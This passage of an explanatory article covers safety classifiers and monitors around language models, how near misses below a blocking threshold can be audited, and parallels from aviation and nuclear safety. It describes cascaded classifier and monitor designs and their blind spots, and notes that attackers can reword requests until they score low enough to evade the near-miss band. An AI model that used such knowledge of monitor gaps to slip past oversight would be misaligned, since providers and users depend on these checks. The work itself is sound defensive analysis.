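# Using below-threshold near misses to recalibrate AI safety classifiers

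## How a safety classifier's score becomes a decision

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, place automated filters around them, usually safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a system, often a smaller AI model, that scores a prompt, a response or both for the risk of a given harm, such as help with a biological weapon. The company compares the score, usually a number between 0 and 1, with a set threshold. If the score is at or above the threshold, the company blocks the item, reroutes it to a weaker model or sends it for review. Otherwise, the item goes through.

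A near miss is an allowed item that scored just below the threshold. The term describes only the score, so the item may be harmful or harmless. A company learns little about the harm it let through by counting blocked items, and the items just below the threshold are the easiest to pull from its logs. Recalibration means using near misses as evidence to change the threshold or the mapping from scores to probabilities.

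Two parties usually influence the decision. The provider runs the model or the classifier and sets the default threshold. The deployer builds an application, such as a tutoring service, on the provider's model and may adjust the filters.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, a toxicology question. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request, and according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a block. If the biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned off automatic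 switching, the conversation pauses instead.

Deployers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API must configure that fallback themselves. Until they do, the API reports a block with only a stop reason, the same one it returns when the model itself refuses. A separate field distinguishes the two by naming the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

A classifier can score the response as well as the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier", built at Anthropic, that first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier then scores each batch of tokens (word fragments) in the context of the prompt, so a long response gets many scores. The response is stopped as soon as one score reaches the threshold, which means an exchange goes through only if its highest score stays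 below it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes a classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. If the activations look dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs, then blocks the answer or lets it resume. Human review comes later and concerns accounts more than single messages. An account that reaches a defined risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person.

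### A film frame with two scores

OpenAI also offers deployers a free classifier that returns scores and leaves the decision to them. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the service, uses a frame from a war film as its example. The classifier scored the frame in 13 categories and flagged it for violence, with a score of 0.860, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.377.

Two deployers could act differently on this result. A children's site that blocks anything flagged for violence would block the frame. An archive of war films that allows violence and blocks only gore would show it, because its graphic violence score of 0.377 is below the threshold. Whether the frame is a near miss for the archive depends on that threshold, which the guide does not give. The example shows only that it is above 0.377. The frame would be a near miss if the threshold were 0.4, but not if it were 0.9.

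OpenAI describes the scores as the model's confidence, but a score of 0.377 means a 38% chance of gore only if the classifier is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, scores match observed rates of harm, so about 10% of the items scored 0.1 turn out to be harmful. A classifier can be useful without calibration. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists accuracy figures of 0.875 for violence and 0.822 for graphic violence, measured on text only. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which measure how well the classifier ranks violating items above the rest. Halving a calibrated classifier's scores would make the implied probabilities wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore these figures, unchanged.

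Scores can also change even if the deployer changes nothing. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that custom policies built on its scores may need recalibration over time.

### The two errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier blocks. In June 2026, a writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had knowingly accepted such errors. It set its classifiers to fire on some requests that were probably benign, a buffer that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Users tend to notice false positives, and some complain.

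The opposite error is allowing a harmful item, and the user doesn't complain because they got what they wanted. If later review finds the item, it becomes a confirmed miss, whatever its score. Recall is the share of all harmful items that the classifier blocks. Lowering the threshold either raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but it also produces more false positives.

Measured recall depends on which harmful items are in the test set. OpenAI reported recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity for the monitoring around GPT-5.6, so the monitoring missed roughly one in five of the harmful cybersecurity test items. The test set was deliberately hard, combining borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. Recall on live traffic could be higher or lower, but a provider can't compute it because it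 doesn't know how many harmful exchanges went unnoticed.

### Three events that share a name

People use "near miss" for at least three different events, and a provider that lumps them together will miscount.

If the threshold is 0.8, an exchange that scores 0.75 goes through. This is a near miss in the strict sense, and a provider can find it without a reviewer by searching the logs for scores in the near-miss band, the range just below the threshold. The logs don't show whether the exchange did any harm. Some exchanges score high even though the model behaved well. For example, OpenAI cautions that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

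A confirmed miss can have any score below the threshold. For example, OpenAI's moderation model does not support images in its hate category and returns 0 for that category when a deployer sends an image without text. A hateful cartoon sent this way would pass a hate filter, and a search of the near-miss band would not find it. It would become a confirmed miss only when someone looked at it and labeled it.

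A later safeguard stops some items that the classifier allowed. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a slower, more careful safety model that sometimes runs after the answer has gone out, which spares users the wait and still lets OpenAI intervene. A related system in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) monitors for a model overstepping its user's instructions. It runs alongside the model's work and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before this monitor intervenes, a weakness common to all such arrangements. A provider can count these late stops without review, since the later safeguard records each one. The count alone doesn't show whether the original score was 0.79 or 0.02, or whether the later safeguard was right.

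A single exchange can fall into all three categories. For example, it may score 0.75, a monitor may cut it off ten seconds later, and a reviewer may label it harmful the following week. Adding the three tallies together would count that exchange three times.

### Two thresholds in a row

Running a good classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen every exchange with a classifier that needs less. Only the exchanges it flags go to the better classifier, which decides whether to block them. Flagging a harmless exchange at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't itself cause a refusal, so the first threshold can be low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this arrangement to passing a request up to a manager.

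The researchers set the two thresholds differently. They set the second so that the better classifier, used by itself, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. This amounts to scoring the conversations and choosing the score that one in a thousand exceeds. They based the first-stage threshold on attacks, setting it low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, where testers try to extract harmful answers.

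With those settings, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second, but it ran on every exchange. If one run of the second classifier costs 1 unit, 100 exchanges cost about 33 units at the first stage and 10 at the second, so the first stage made up about 77% of the total cost.

Cunningham and colleagues call this "calibrating" the thresholds, which is different from calibrating scores to match probabilities. A 0.1% flag rate limits how often the filter interrupts ordinary conversations but doesn't determine recall, and the researchers had to test robustness separately by paying people to attack the system. The rate can also differ on live traffic. A single exchange classifier with its threshold set for 0.1% on WildChat refused 0.038% of production queries, and an older pair of classifiers set to the same rate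 refused 0.073%. The likely reason is distribution shift, a difference between the traffic a classifier sees and the traffic it was tuned on.

The final version of the system replaced the lightweight first-stage classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations of the model it guards, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, down from 10%. For an escalated exchange, the final score was a weighted sum of the two stages' logits (the raw values before conversion to a 0–1 scale), with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier.

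Anthropic ran this version in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it over all queries. The flagged queries may therefore include harmful requests as well as false positives, and only labelling could establish how many of each.

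The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have blocked 0.05%. So out of every 110 exchanges that the probe escalated, the full system would have blocked one and allowed 109. Those 109 are a ready supply of near misses, because the lightweight probe flagged each one, a better classifier cleared it, and the provider already has both scores.

The near-miss band should be based on the final score, because an exchange that scored just above the probe's low threshold may have a final score far below the blocking threshold. Exchanges that scored below the probe's threshold never received a second score, so the band omits any harmful requests among them.

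OpenAI's version would be a poorer source of near misses. For GPT-5.6, and still for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its first tier escalates content by topic, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It can therefore escalate both a student's question about cell membranes and a request for help modifying a toxin. The second tier then classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk classes. An exchange that this system escalates but allows is similar in topic to the blocked ones, but not necessarily in risk. A provider with this design would find better near misses among responses in the classes just below those it blocks.

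### A day of illustrative traffic

The figures in the table below are invented for illustration. They cover one day at a provider with 1,000,000 exchanges and a threshold of 0.8. Each exchange is counted once, at its highest score.

| Score | Exchanges per day | Share of traffic | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.8 and above | 1,000 | 0.1% | Blocked |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 4,000 | 0.4% | Allowed |
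| 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 45,000 | 4.5% | Allowed |
| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 95% | Allowed |

The proportions are at least plausible. The blocked share equals the WildChat budget, and the 50,000 exchanges scoring 0.1 or above are 5% of traffic, close to the share Anthropic's probe escalated.

If the provider counts scores from 0.5 to 0.8 as near misses, it has 4,000 near misses a day. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise daily blocks from 1,000 to 5,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the 4,000 are harmful, which the provider can learn only through review.

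The provider can't skip the review and trust the scores, because the table doesn't show whether they are calibrated. If they were, at least half of the 4,000 near misses would be harmful, or 2,000 exchanges, as would at least a tenth of the 45,000 in the next row, or another 4,500. Even if all 1,000 blocked exchanges were harmful and the bottom row contained no harmful ones, the filter would be stopping only 1,000 of 7,500 harmful exchanges, a recall of 13% at best. So either this illustrative provider's filter misses most harmful exchanges, or its scores of 0.3 and 0.6 correspond to probabilities of harm well below 30% and 60%. The provider can find out which is true only by labelling some of the exchanges it let through.

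## What other industries learned from near misses

Aviation and nuclear power have few accidents to learn from, so for about fifty years their regulators have also studied events that almost became accidents. In those industries, a near miss is an event that almost caused harm, such as two aircraft passing 200 feet apart. This field uses the term for an exchange that was almost blocked, such as one that scored 0.75, whether or not it was close to causing harm.

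### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots about the incident, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

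The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 and brought in NASA to run it the following year. Pilots who report a near miss are often admitting that they broke a rule, and the FAA can fine them and suspend their certificates. NASA can't do either, so it could receive the reports as a neutral party while the FAA funded the program. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

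Anyone involved in aviation can file a report with NASA. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Private pilots and flight attendants sent more than 1,300 per group, and air traffic controllers sent 266.

The FAA also gives people a reason to file. It may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists:

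- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned or should have learned of it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs attention, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Analysts also merge reports of the same event, pick some for detailed coding and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original report. The coded record goes into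 a public database. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

NASA has no authority to correct the hazards reported to it. Its counts are also hard to interpret, because people choose whether to report. Monthly reports have grown from about 400 in the early days to more than 10,000, though flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. The number of reports sets a minimum for the number of events but gives little information about whether events are becoming more common.

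### A probability for each nuclear near miss

Besides counting events, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its Accident Sequence Precursor program to estimate how close each one came to damaging a reactor's core. The program grew out of a 1978 review that urged the NRC to make more use of operating data, and out of the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Plants must report certain failures to the NRC. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system, and screens out about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest, using a risk model of the individual plant where they need one. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an event occurred that could have started an accident, such as a loss of grid power, analysts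 calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have led to core damage, given what had already failed and what else could have failed. If a safety component was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

To illustrate the first calculation with invented numbers, suppose a plant loses grid power and has two backup generators and a battery-powered pump. Any one of them could protect the core, and each fails independently one time in 100. The conditional probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If one generator was already broken that day, the probability is one in 10,000. The core survives in both cases, so a simple count would treat the two events as equal.

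An event normally counts as a "precursor" at a conditional probability of one in a million and as a "significant precursor", which the NRC reports to Congress, at one in a thousand. The threshold can be higher when a reactor has shut down unexpectedly. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana triggered an automatic shutdown. Analysts put the conditional probability at six in a million, but the event didn't count as a precursor because, for shutdowns, the NRC disregards anything less dangerous than a lasting loss of the plant's normal means of removing heat. At Waterford, such a loss carries a conditional probability of 18 in a million.

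Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were accident precursors. The tenth precursor, a generator's failure during a test, came from an inspection finding, and the plant had not filed an event report about it.

The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An organization that only counts its near misses could therefore see the count fall in a year when the risk rose. Risk was similarly concentrated over a longer period. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that of the 63,005 events and conditions the program evaluated for 1969 to 2005, only 262 had a risk above one in a million, 26 above one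 in a thousand, and three above one in ten.

These probabilities are only as accurate as the plant models used to calculate them. If a model treats two generators as independent when the same flood would disable both, the calculated probability will be far too low. The NRC therefore uses the program to correct its models as well as to rank events.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet with 64 people aboard was approaching Reagan National Airport from the south. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted helicopter path along the river's east bank. The controller asked the jet's pilots to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, which took them over the helicopter's path. A helicopter directly above the shoreline at the route's 200-foot ceiling would be about 75 feet below a jet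 descending to runway 33, with less vertical separation farther out over the water.

Two minutes before a jet and a helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. They said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and he agreed. With 17 seconds left, he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" but gave no order to climb or descend, because it is designed to suppress such orders below 900 feet to limit needless alarms. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision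 Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a review of 944,179 commercial operations at Reagan National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024, before the collision. On 15,214 occasions, an airplane and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, or about one for every 11,000 operations, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. All 85 involved an arriving airplane. The counts come from radar, which doesn't show whether the pilots had each other in sight, so many of the 15,214 may have been routine.

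How common the close calls looked depended on which record one consulted.

| Record of close calls near the airport | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Radar, within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | about 4,700 |
| Radar, within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 26 |
| Pilots' reports through airline programs | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 18 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 8 |
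| Reports to ASRS | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 |

In the last of the ASRS reports, from April 2024, an airline pilot described getting a collision alert on approach because of a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot said the controllers had given no warning, and suggested timing arrivals to avoid helicopter traffic on the river.

### Why the data prompted no action

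The FAA's automated system for finding dangerous encounters calculates a risk index from how close two aircraft are, how close they are about to get and how fast they are converging. It sends encounters past a threshold to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it sent them 874 encounters from the area around Reagan National Airport (DCA). The reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told Congress that the board attributed this to subjective reviews that focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, rather than on whether two aircraft had nearly collided.

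This part of the story is the closest parallel to a safety classifier. The automated score worked, but the information was lost during labelling. A provider could make the same mistake by asking reviewers whether an exchange violated the usage policy when it wants to know whether the answer would have helped someone do harm.

No one routinely tallied the encounters, either. The FAA had no standard distance at which two aircraft counted as "too close", so it was hard to compare airports or follow one airport over time. One comparison misleadingly made Reagan National look safer than average. Collision-avoidance systems issued 13.9 orders to climb or descend per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationwide, but the systems suppress those orders at low altitude, where the helicopters were. An FAA data-sharing program had identified some risk near bridges farther from the airport,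 but it couldn't detect the same kind of event closer in.

Much of the information also stayed inside the organization that collected it. The airline had no access to the radar data on close encounters. The Army had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know how often they flew above the route's ceiling. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they were setting off alerts in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

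Some controllers saw the danger after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, and their working group proposed moving or eliminating that stretch of Route 4. Members recalled that senior managers never told them why the proposal wasn't adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying hotspots are for movements on the airport surface. The FAA removed that section of Route 4 about six weeks after the collision. According to its *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, in February 2025 it also temporarily stopped the airport's use of visual separation between helicopters and airplanes.

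I don't think missing data explains all of this. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* cites the FAA's failures to review the data it had and to act on recommendations. The board asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and tell the parties involved while the records still exist.

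### Do near misses predict disasters?

The 1974 and 2025 crashes each followed near misses at the same location, but this is weaker evidence that near misses predict crashes than it looks. Investigators search for earlier near misses after a disaster, and they will usually find some in a system that produces thousands. A fair test would also count the places where near misses accumulated without a crash.

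The belief that small events predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he wrote that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this 300:29:1 ratio as a triangle and conclude that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base will also reduce the major injuries at the top.

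That conclusion also depends on the assumption that minor and major events have the same causes, and that luck determines which one occurs. Safety researchers call this the common-cause hypothesis. It is reasonable for hammers dropped from scaffolding. A dropped hammer may miss a worker, bruise him or kill him, so halving the number of drops should roughly halve the deaths. But if a refinery's minor injuries are mostly cuts and falls, while its deaths come from explosions, better gloves and handrails would reduce the injuries at the base of the triangle without preventing explosions.

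An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel under James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Heinrich's ratio also can't be checked because his underlying records are unavailable, as the safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011).

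The common-cause hypothesis has held up better than the ratio. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested it on British railway incidents in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004). They sorted causes into 21 types and compared how often each appeared in near misses, in events that led to damage, and in events that led to injury or death. Only three types differed significantly. The Washington reports fit this result. Before the collision, pilots and controllers had described garbled radio calls, one controller doing two jobs, helicopters above their altitude limit, and trouble on the approach to runway 33. All four featured in the accident.

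Near misses can show how a particular kind of accident is likely to happen, provided they are failures of that kind. There is no fixed ratio between the number of near misses and the number of disasters.

### Estimating crashes from close calls

Traffic engineers can estimate crash rates from near misses without assuming a fixed ratio between the two. They film a junction and measure how closely vehicles miss each other, for example as the time between one car leaving a spot and another arriving there. A margin of zero is a crash. Crashes are too rare to count in a few weeks of video, but small margins are common enough to count, and engineers can use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to extrapolate from them to zero.

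The engineer first picks a cutoff *u* and calls any margin below it a conflict. The amounts by which conflicts fall below the cutoff then follow, approximately, a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution. This gives

expected crashes per year = N × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where N is the number of conflicts per year, σ (the scale) measures how far below the cutoff they typically fall, and ξ (the shape) controls how quickly the most extreme cases thin out. As ξ approaches zero the curve becomes exponential, and the formula simplifies to N × e^(−u/σ).

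Suppose a junction has 200 conflicts a year with margins under 1.5 seconds, and the amounts by which they fall below 1.5 seconds fit an exponential curve with a scale of 0.2 seconds. The average conflict then has a margin of 1.3 seconds. The chance that a conflict's margin reaches zero, which means a crash, is e^(−1.5/0.2) = e^(−7.5), or about 0.00055. Multiplying by 200 gives about 0.11 crashes a year, or one every nine years.

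The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from margins of around 1.3 seconds to a margin of zero. If the engineer estimates the scale from one year's 200 conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for the scale is about 0.17 to 0.23 seconds, which gives a range of about 0.03 to 0.28 crashes a year. The estimate depends more on the shape, ξ, than on the scale. It would be 0.74 crashes a year with ξ at 0.1 and 0.0002 with ξ at −0.1, and 200 conflicts are too few to tell these shapes apart reliably.

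Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tried the method on right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). At seven of 12 sites, their estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval based on historical crash records. That is encouraging for a method that used no crash data, though the short observation period gave the estimates large variances.

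### What carries over to classifiers

Logging is a provider's clearest advantage. The classifier scores every exchange it sees, so the provider can find its near misses without needing anyone to confess or offering immunity, though immunity becomes relevant again once companies report to outsiders. The provider's starting point resembles the radar row in the table above more than the ASRS row. But radar alone was not enough for the FAA, and a log is useful only if someone defines the near-miss band in advance, counts the exchanges that fall in it and has the authority to act on the count.

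Automatic records also miss some events. In a two-stage system like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, the second stage could record few near misses because little harmful traffic is arriving, or because the first stage is failing to flag it. Similarly, Reagan National's low alert rate partly reflected where the alerts were switched off.

The NRC's way of weighting events could in principle be applied to AI safety classifiers. If 10% of the exchanges in some group are harmful and a later monitor would stop 90% of those, then about 1% of the group ends in a harmful answer that nothing stops. Without the monitor, that share is 10%, even if the classifier scores are identical. But the 10% estimate has to come from labelled exchanges or a calibrated classifier. The monitor may also well miss the same exchanges that fooled the classifier, as with the two generators in the flood.

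Extreme value estimation carries over much less well, because a score is not a physical distance from harm. A margin of 0.5 seconds is closer to a crash than a margin of one second, but an exchange that scores 0.75 only looks more like what the classifier treats as harmful than one that scores 0.6. Extrapolating from the scores also estimates the wrong quantity. In the illustrative traffic table from the first section, 4,000 exchanges a day score between 0.5 and 0.8. Fitting a curve to them would estimate how many exchanges reach 0.8, which the provider already knows is 1,000 because it blocked them. It would not estimate how many of the 4,000 were harmful.

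The traffic engineers could also compare their estimates with crash records. If a model gives someone useful help with a weapon, the provider may never learn what that person did with it or whether they gave up. It has to use reviewers' labels in place of outcomes, which is the same weakness the FAA's 874 reviews had. Two careful reviewers can disagree about whether an answer was dangerous, and the provider may have no outcome data to settle the disagreement.

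Finally, some of a classifier's users are trying to cause a miss, whereas pilots and drivers are trying to avoid an accident. An attacker who sees one wording blocked can try others until one gets through. If the attacker stops at the first success, these attempts may bunch just below the threshold, which makes the near-miss band a good place to look. But an attacker who finds a wording that scores 0.02 drops out of the band, and the provider's near-miss count falls.

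## Estimating how much harm passes below the threshold

A harmful exchange that scores 0.02 is outside the near-miss band, and nobody is likely to complain about it. Reviewers' time is expensive, so companies tend to use it on what the classifier flagged. In the illustrative traffic table from the first section, suppose reviewers label all 1,000 of the day's blocked exchanges and find 700 harmful. The provider now knows that 30% of its blocks are false positives, but it can't calculate recall because it doesn't know how many of the other 999,000 exchanges are harmful. If it used only the labels it has, it would calculate a recall of 100%, because it blocked every harmful exchange it knows about.

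### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail. A court finds out whether a defendant skips the hearing only if the judge released that defendant, so the records contain no outcomes for the people whom judges jailed. Anyone who tests a prediction algorithm on those records is therefore testing it only on defendants whom judges chose to release.

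Missing outcome data affects some comparisons more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right, but it had no such record if an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved. Without further assumptions, it could only calculate a best case, in which all those applicants would have repaid, and a worst case, in which they would all have defaulted.

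Medical researchers have called the same problem verification bias for decades, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose quick test was positive, they will rarely find the patients the quick test missed, so the quick test will look more sensitive than it is.

Providers can fill in missing labels more easily than courts or lenders can. A court can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have skipped a hearing, but a provider can label an allowed exchange by reading it, as long as it still has the logs. If the classifier blocks a prompt before the model answers, there is no answer to review, so reviewers can judge only the request. The figure of 700 harmful blocks is therefore partly a judgement about what people asked for.

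To fill the gap, a provider needs an audit sample, a set of allowed exchanges that it picks at random with known probabilities and then labels. Every allowed exchange must have some chance of selection, because standard statistical corrections for selective data depend on this condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that selective labelling usually violates it, because the cases that people find easy to dismiss never get a label. A provider that reviews only scores above 0.5 gives 995,000 of its million exchanges no chance of selection.

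### Sampling every band

A simple random sample of all allowed traffic would meet the condition but waste most of the reviewers' time. Of 2,000 exchanges sampled this way from the illustrative table, about eight would come from the near-miss band. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the traffic into score bands and sampling randomly from each, at a higher rate where harm is more likely.

The raw results then over-represent the high-scoring bands, so the provider has to weight them. If an exchange had a one in 10 chance of selection, it stands for 10 exchanges. If it had a one in 950 chance, it stands for 950. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952:

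estimated harmful exchanges = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the reviewed exchanges. The label yᵢ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and πᵢ is the probability that exchange i would enter the sample. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all the samples the provider might have drawn equals the true total. Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* demonstrate this in an example with three farms by listing every possible sample.

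The general formula for the variance also needs, for each pair of exchanges, the probability of drawing both. With a simple random sample inside each band it reduces to something easier, which *Optimum Allocation* (2025), a statistics lecture, gives for any kind of measurement. For yes-or-no labels, the estimated variance is

Σ N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

where the sum runs over the bands, N is the number of exchanges in a band, n is the number reviewed and p is the share of those that were harmful. The square root is the standard error, and about two standard errors either side of the estimate make a 95% confidence interval, as long as the reviewers found more than a handful of harmful items.

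Suppose the illustrative provider reviews 2,000 allowed exchanges, in addition to the blocked ones, with these invented results:

| Score | Exchanges per day | Reviewed | Harmful | Each stands for | Estimated harmful per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 and above (blocked) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 4,000 | 400 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 45,000 | 600 | 6 | 75 | 450 |
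| Below 0.1 | 950,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 |

The estimate is that 850 harmful exchanges a day get through. Recall is 700 out of 1,550, or 45%.

The review also shows that, in this example, the scores overstate the probability of harm and the filter misses most harmful exchanges, which the traffic table alone could not establish. Only 10% of exchanges scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 were harmful, and only 1% of those scoring between 0.1 and 0.5, but slightly more than half of the estimated harm got past the filter.

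The two middle bands contribute similar amounts to the total, but the near-miss estimate is much more precise. Its standard error is 57, which gives an interval of roughly 290 to 510 a day. The estimate of 450 for the band below depends on only six exchanges. An exact interval, which suits such small counts better than the two-standard-errors rule, runs from about 165 to 970. Across that range, recall could be from 34% to 55%, if the near-miss estimate is right and there is no harm in the lowest band.

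### What zero harmful exchanges can prove

For the lowest band, the estimator gives zero harmful exchanges and the variance formula gives zero uncertainty. The uncertainty estimate is wrong because 949,000 exchanges in the band went unread.

Reviewers who find no harm in a random sample of 1,000 exchanges from the band can still estimate an upper limit on the harmful share. If that share is p, the chance that all 1,000 are harmless is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.3%, or about 2,850 of the band's 950,000 daily exchanges. In general, when a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

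At that limit, 3,700 harmful exchanges a day get through instead of 850, and recall is 700 out of 4,400, or about 16%. The provider's evidence is therefore consistent with both a filter that stops nearly half of the harmful exchanges and one that stops less than a sixth.

A provider that had studied only its near misses would have counted 400 missed exchanges and put recall at 64%, which is far too high. The near-miss band holds nearly half of the misses that the audit found, but it would hold only 11% of all misses if the lowest band contained as many as its upper limit allows. Data from the near-miss band can't show which figure is closer, so near misses alone can't set an upper limit on total misses.

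Drug safety researchers use the rule of three for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding zero events doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and advises asking how many patients the trial followed and how thoroughly it checked for side effects. Complaints can't replace a sample, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance tells drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by patients and doctors.

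One harmful exchange sampled from the lowest band would change the estimates just as sharply. It would represent 950 exchanges, raising the estimate of missed harm from 850 to 1,800 a day and lowering estimated recall from 45% to 28%. Providers should expect such jumps and shouldn't read much into a single day's estimates.

### Using the score without trusting it

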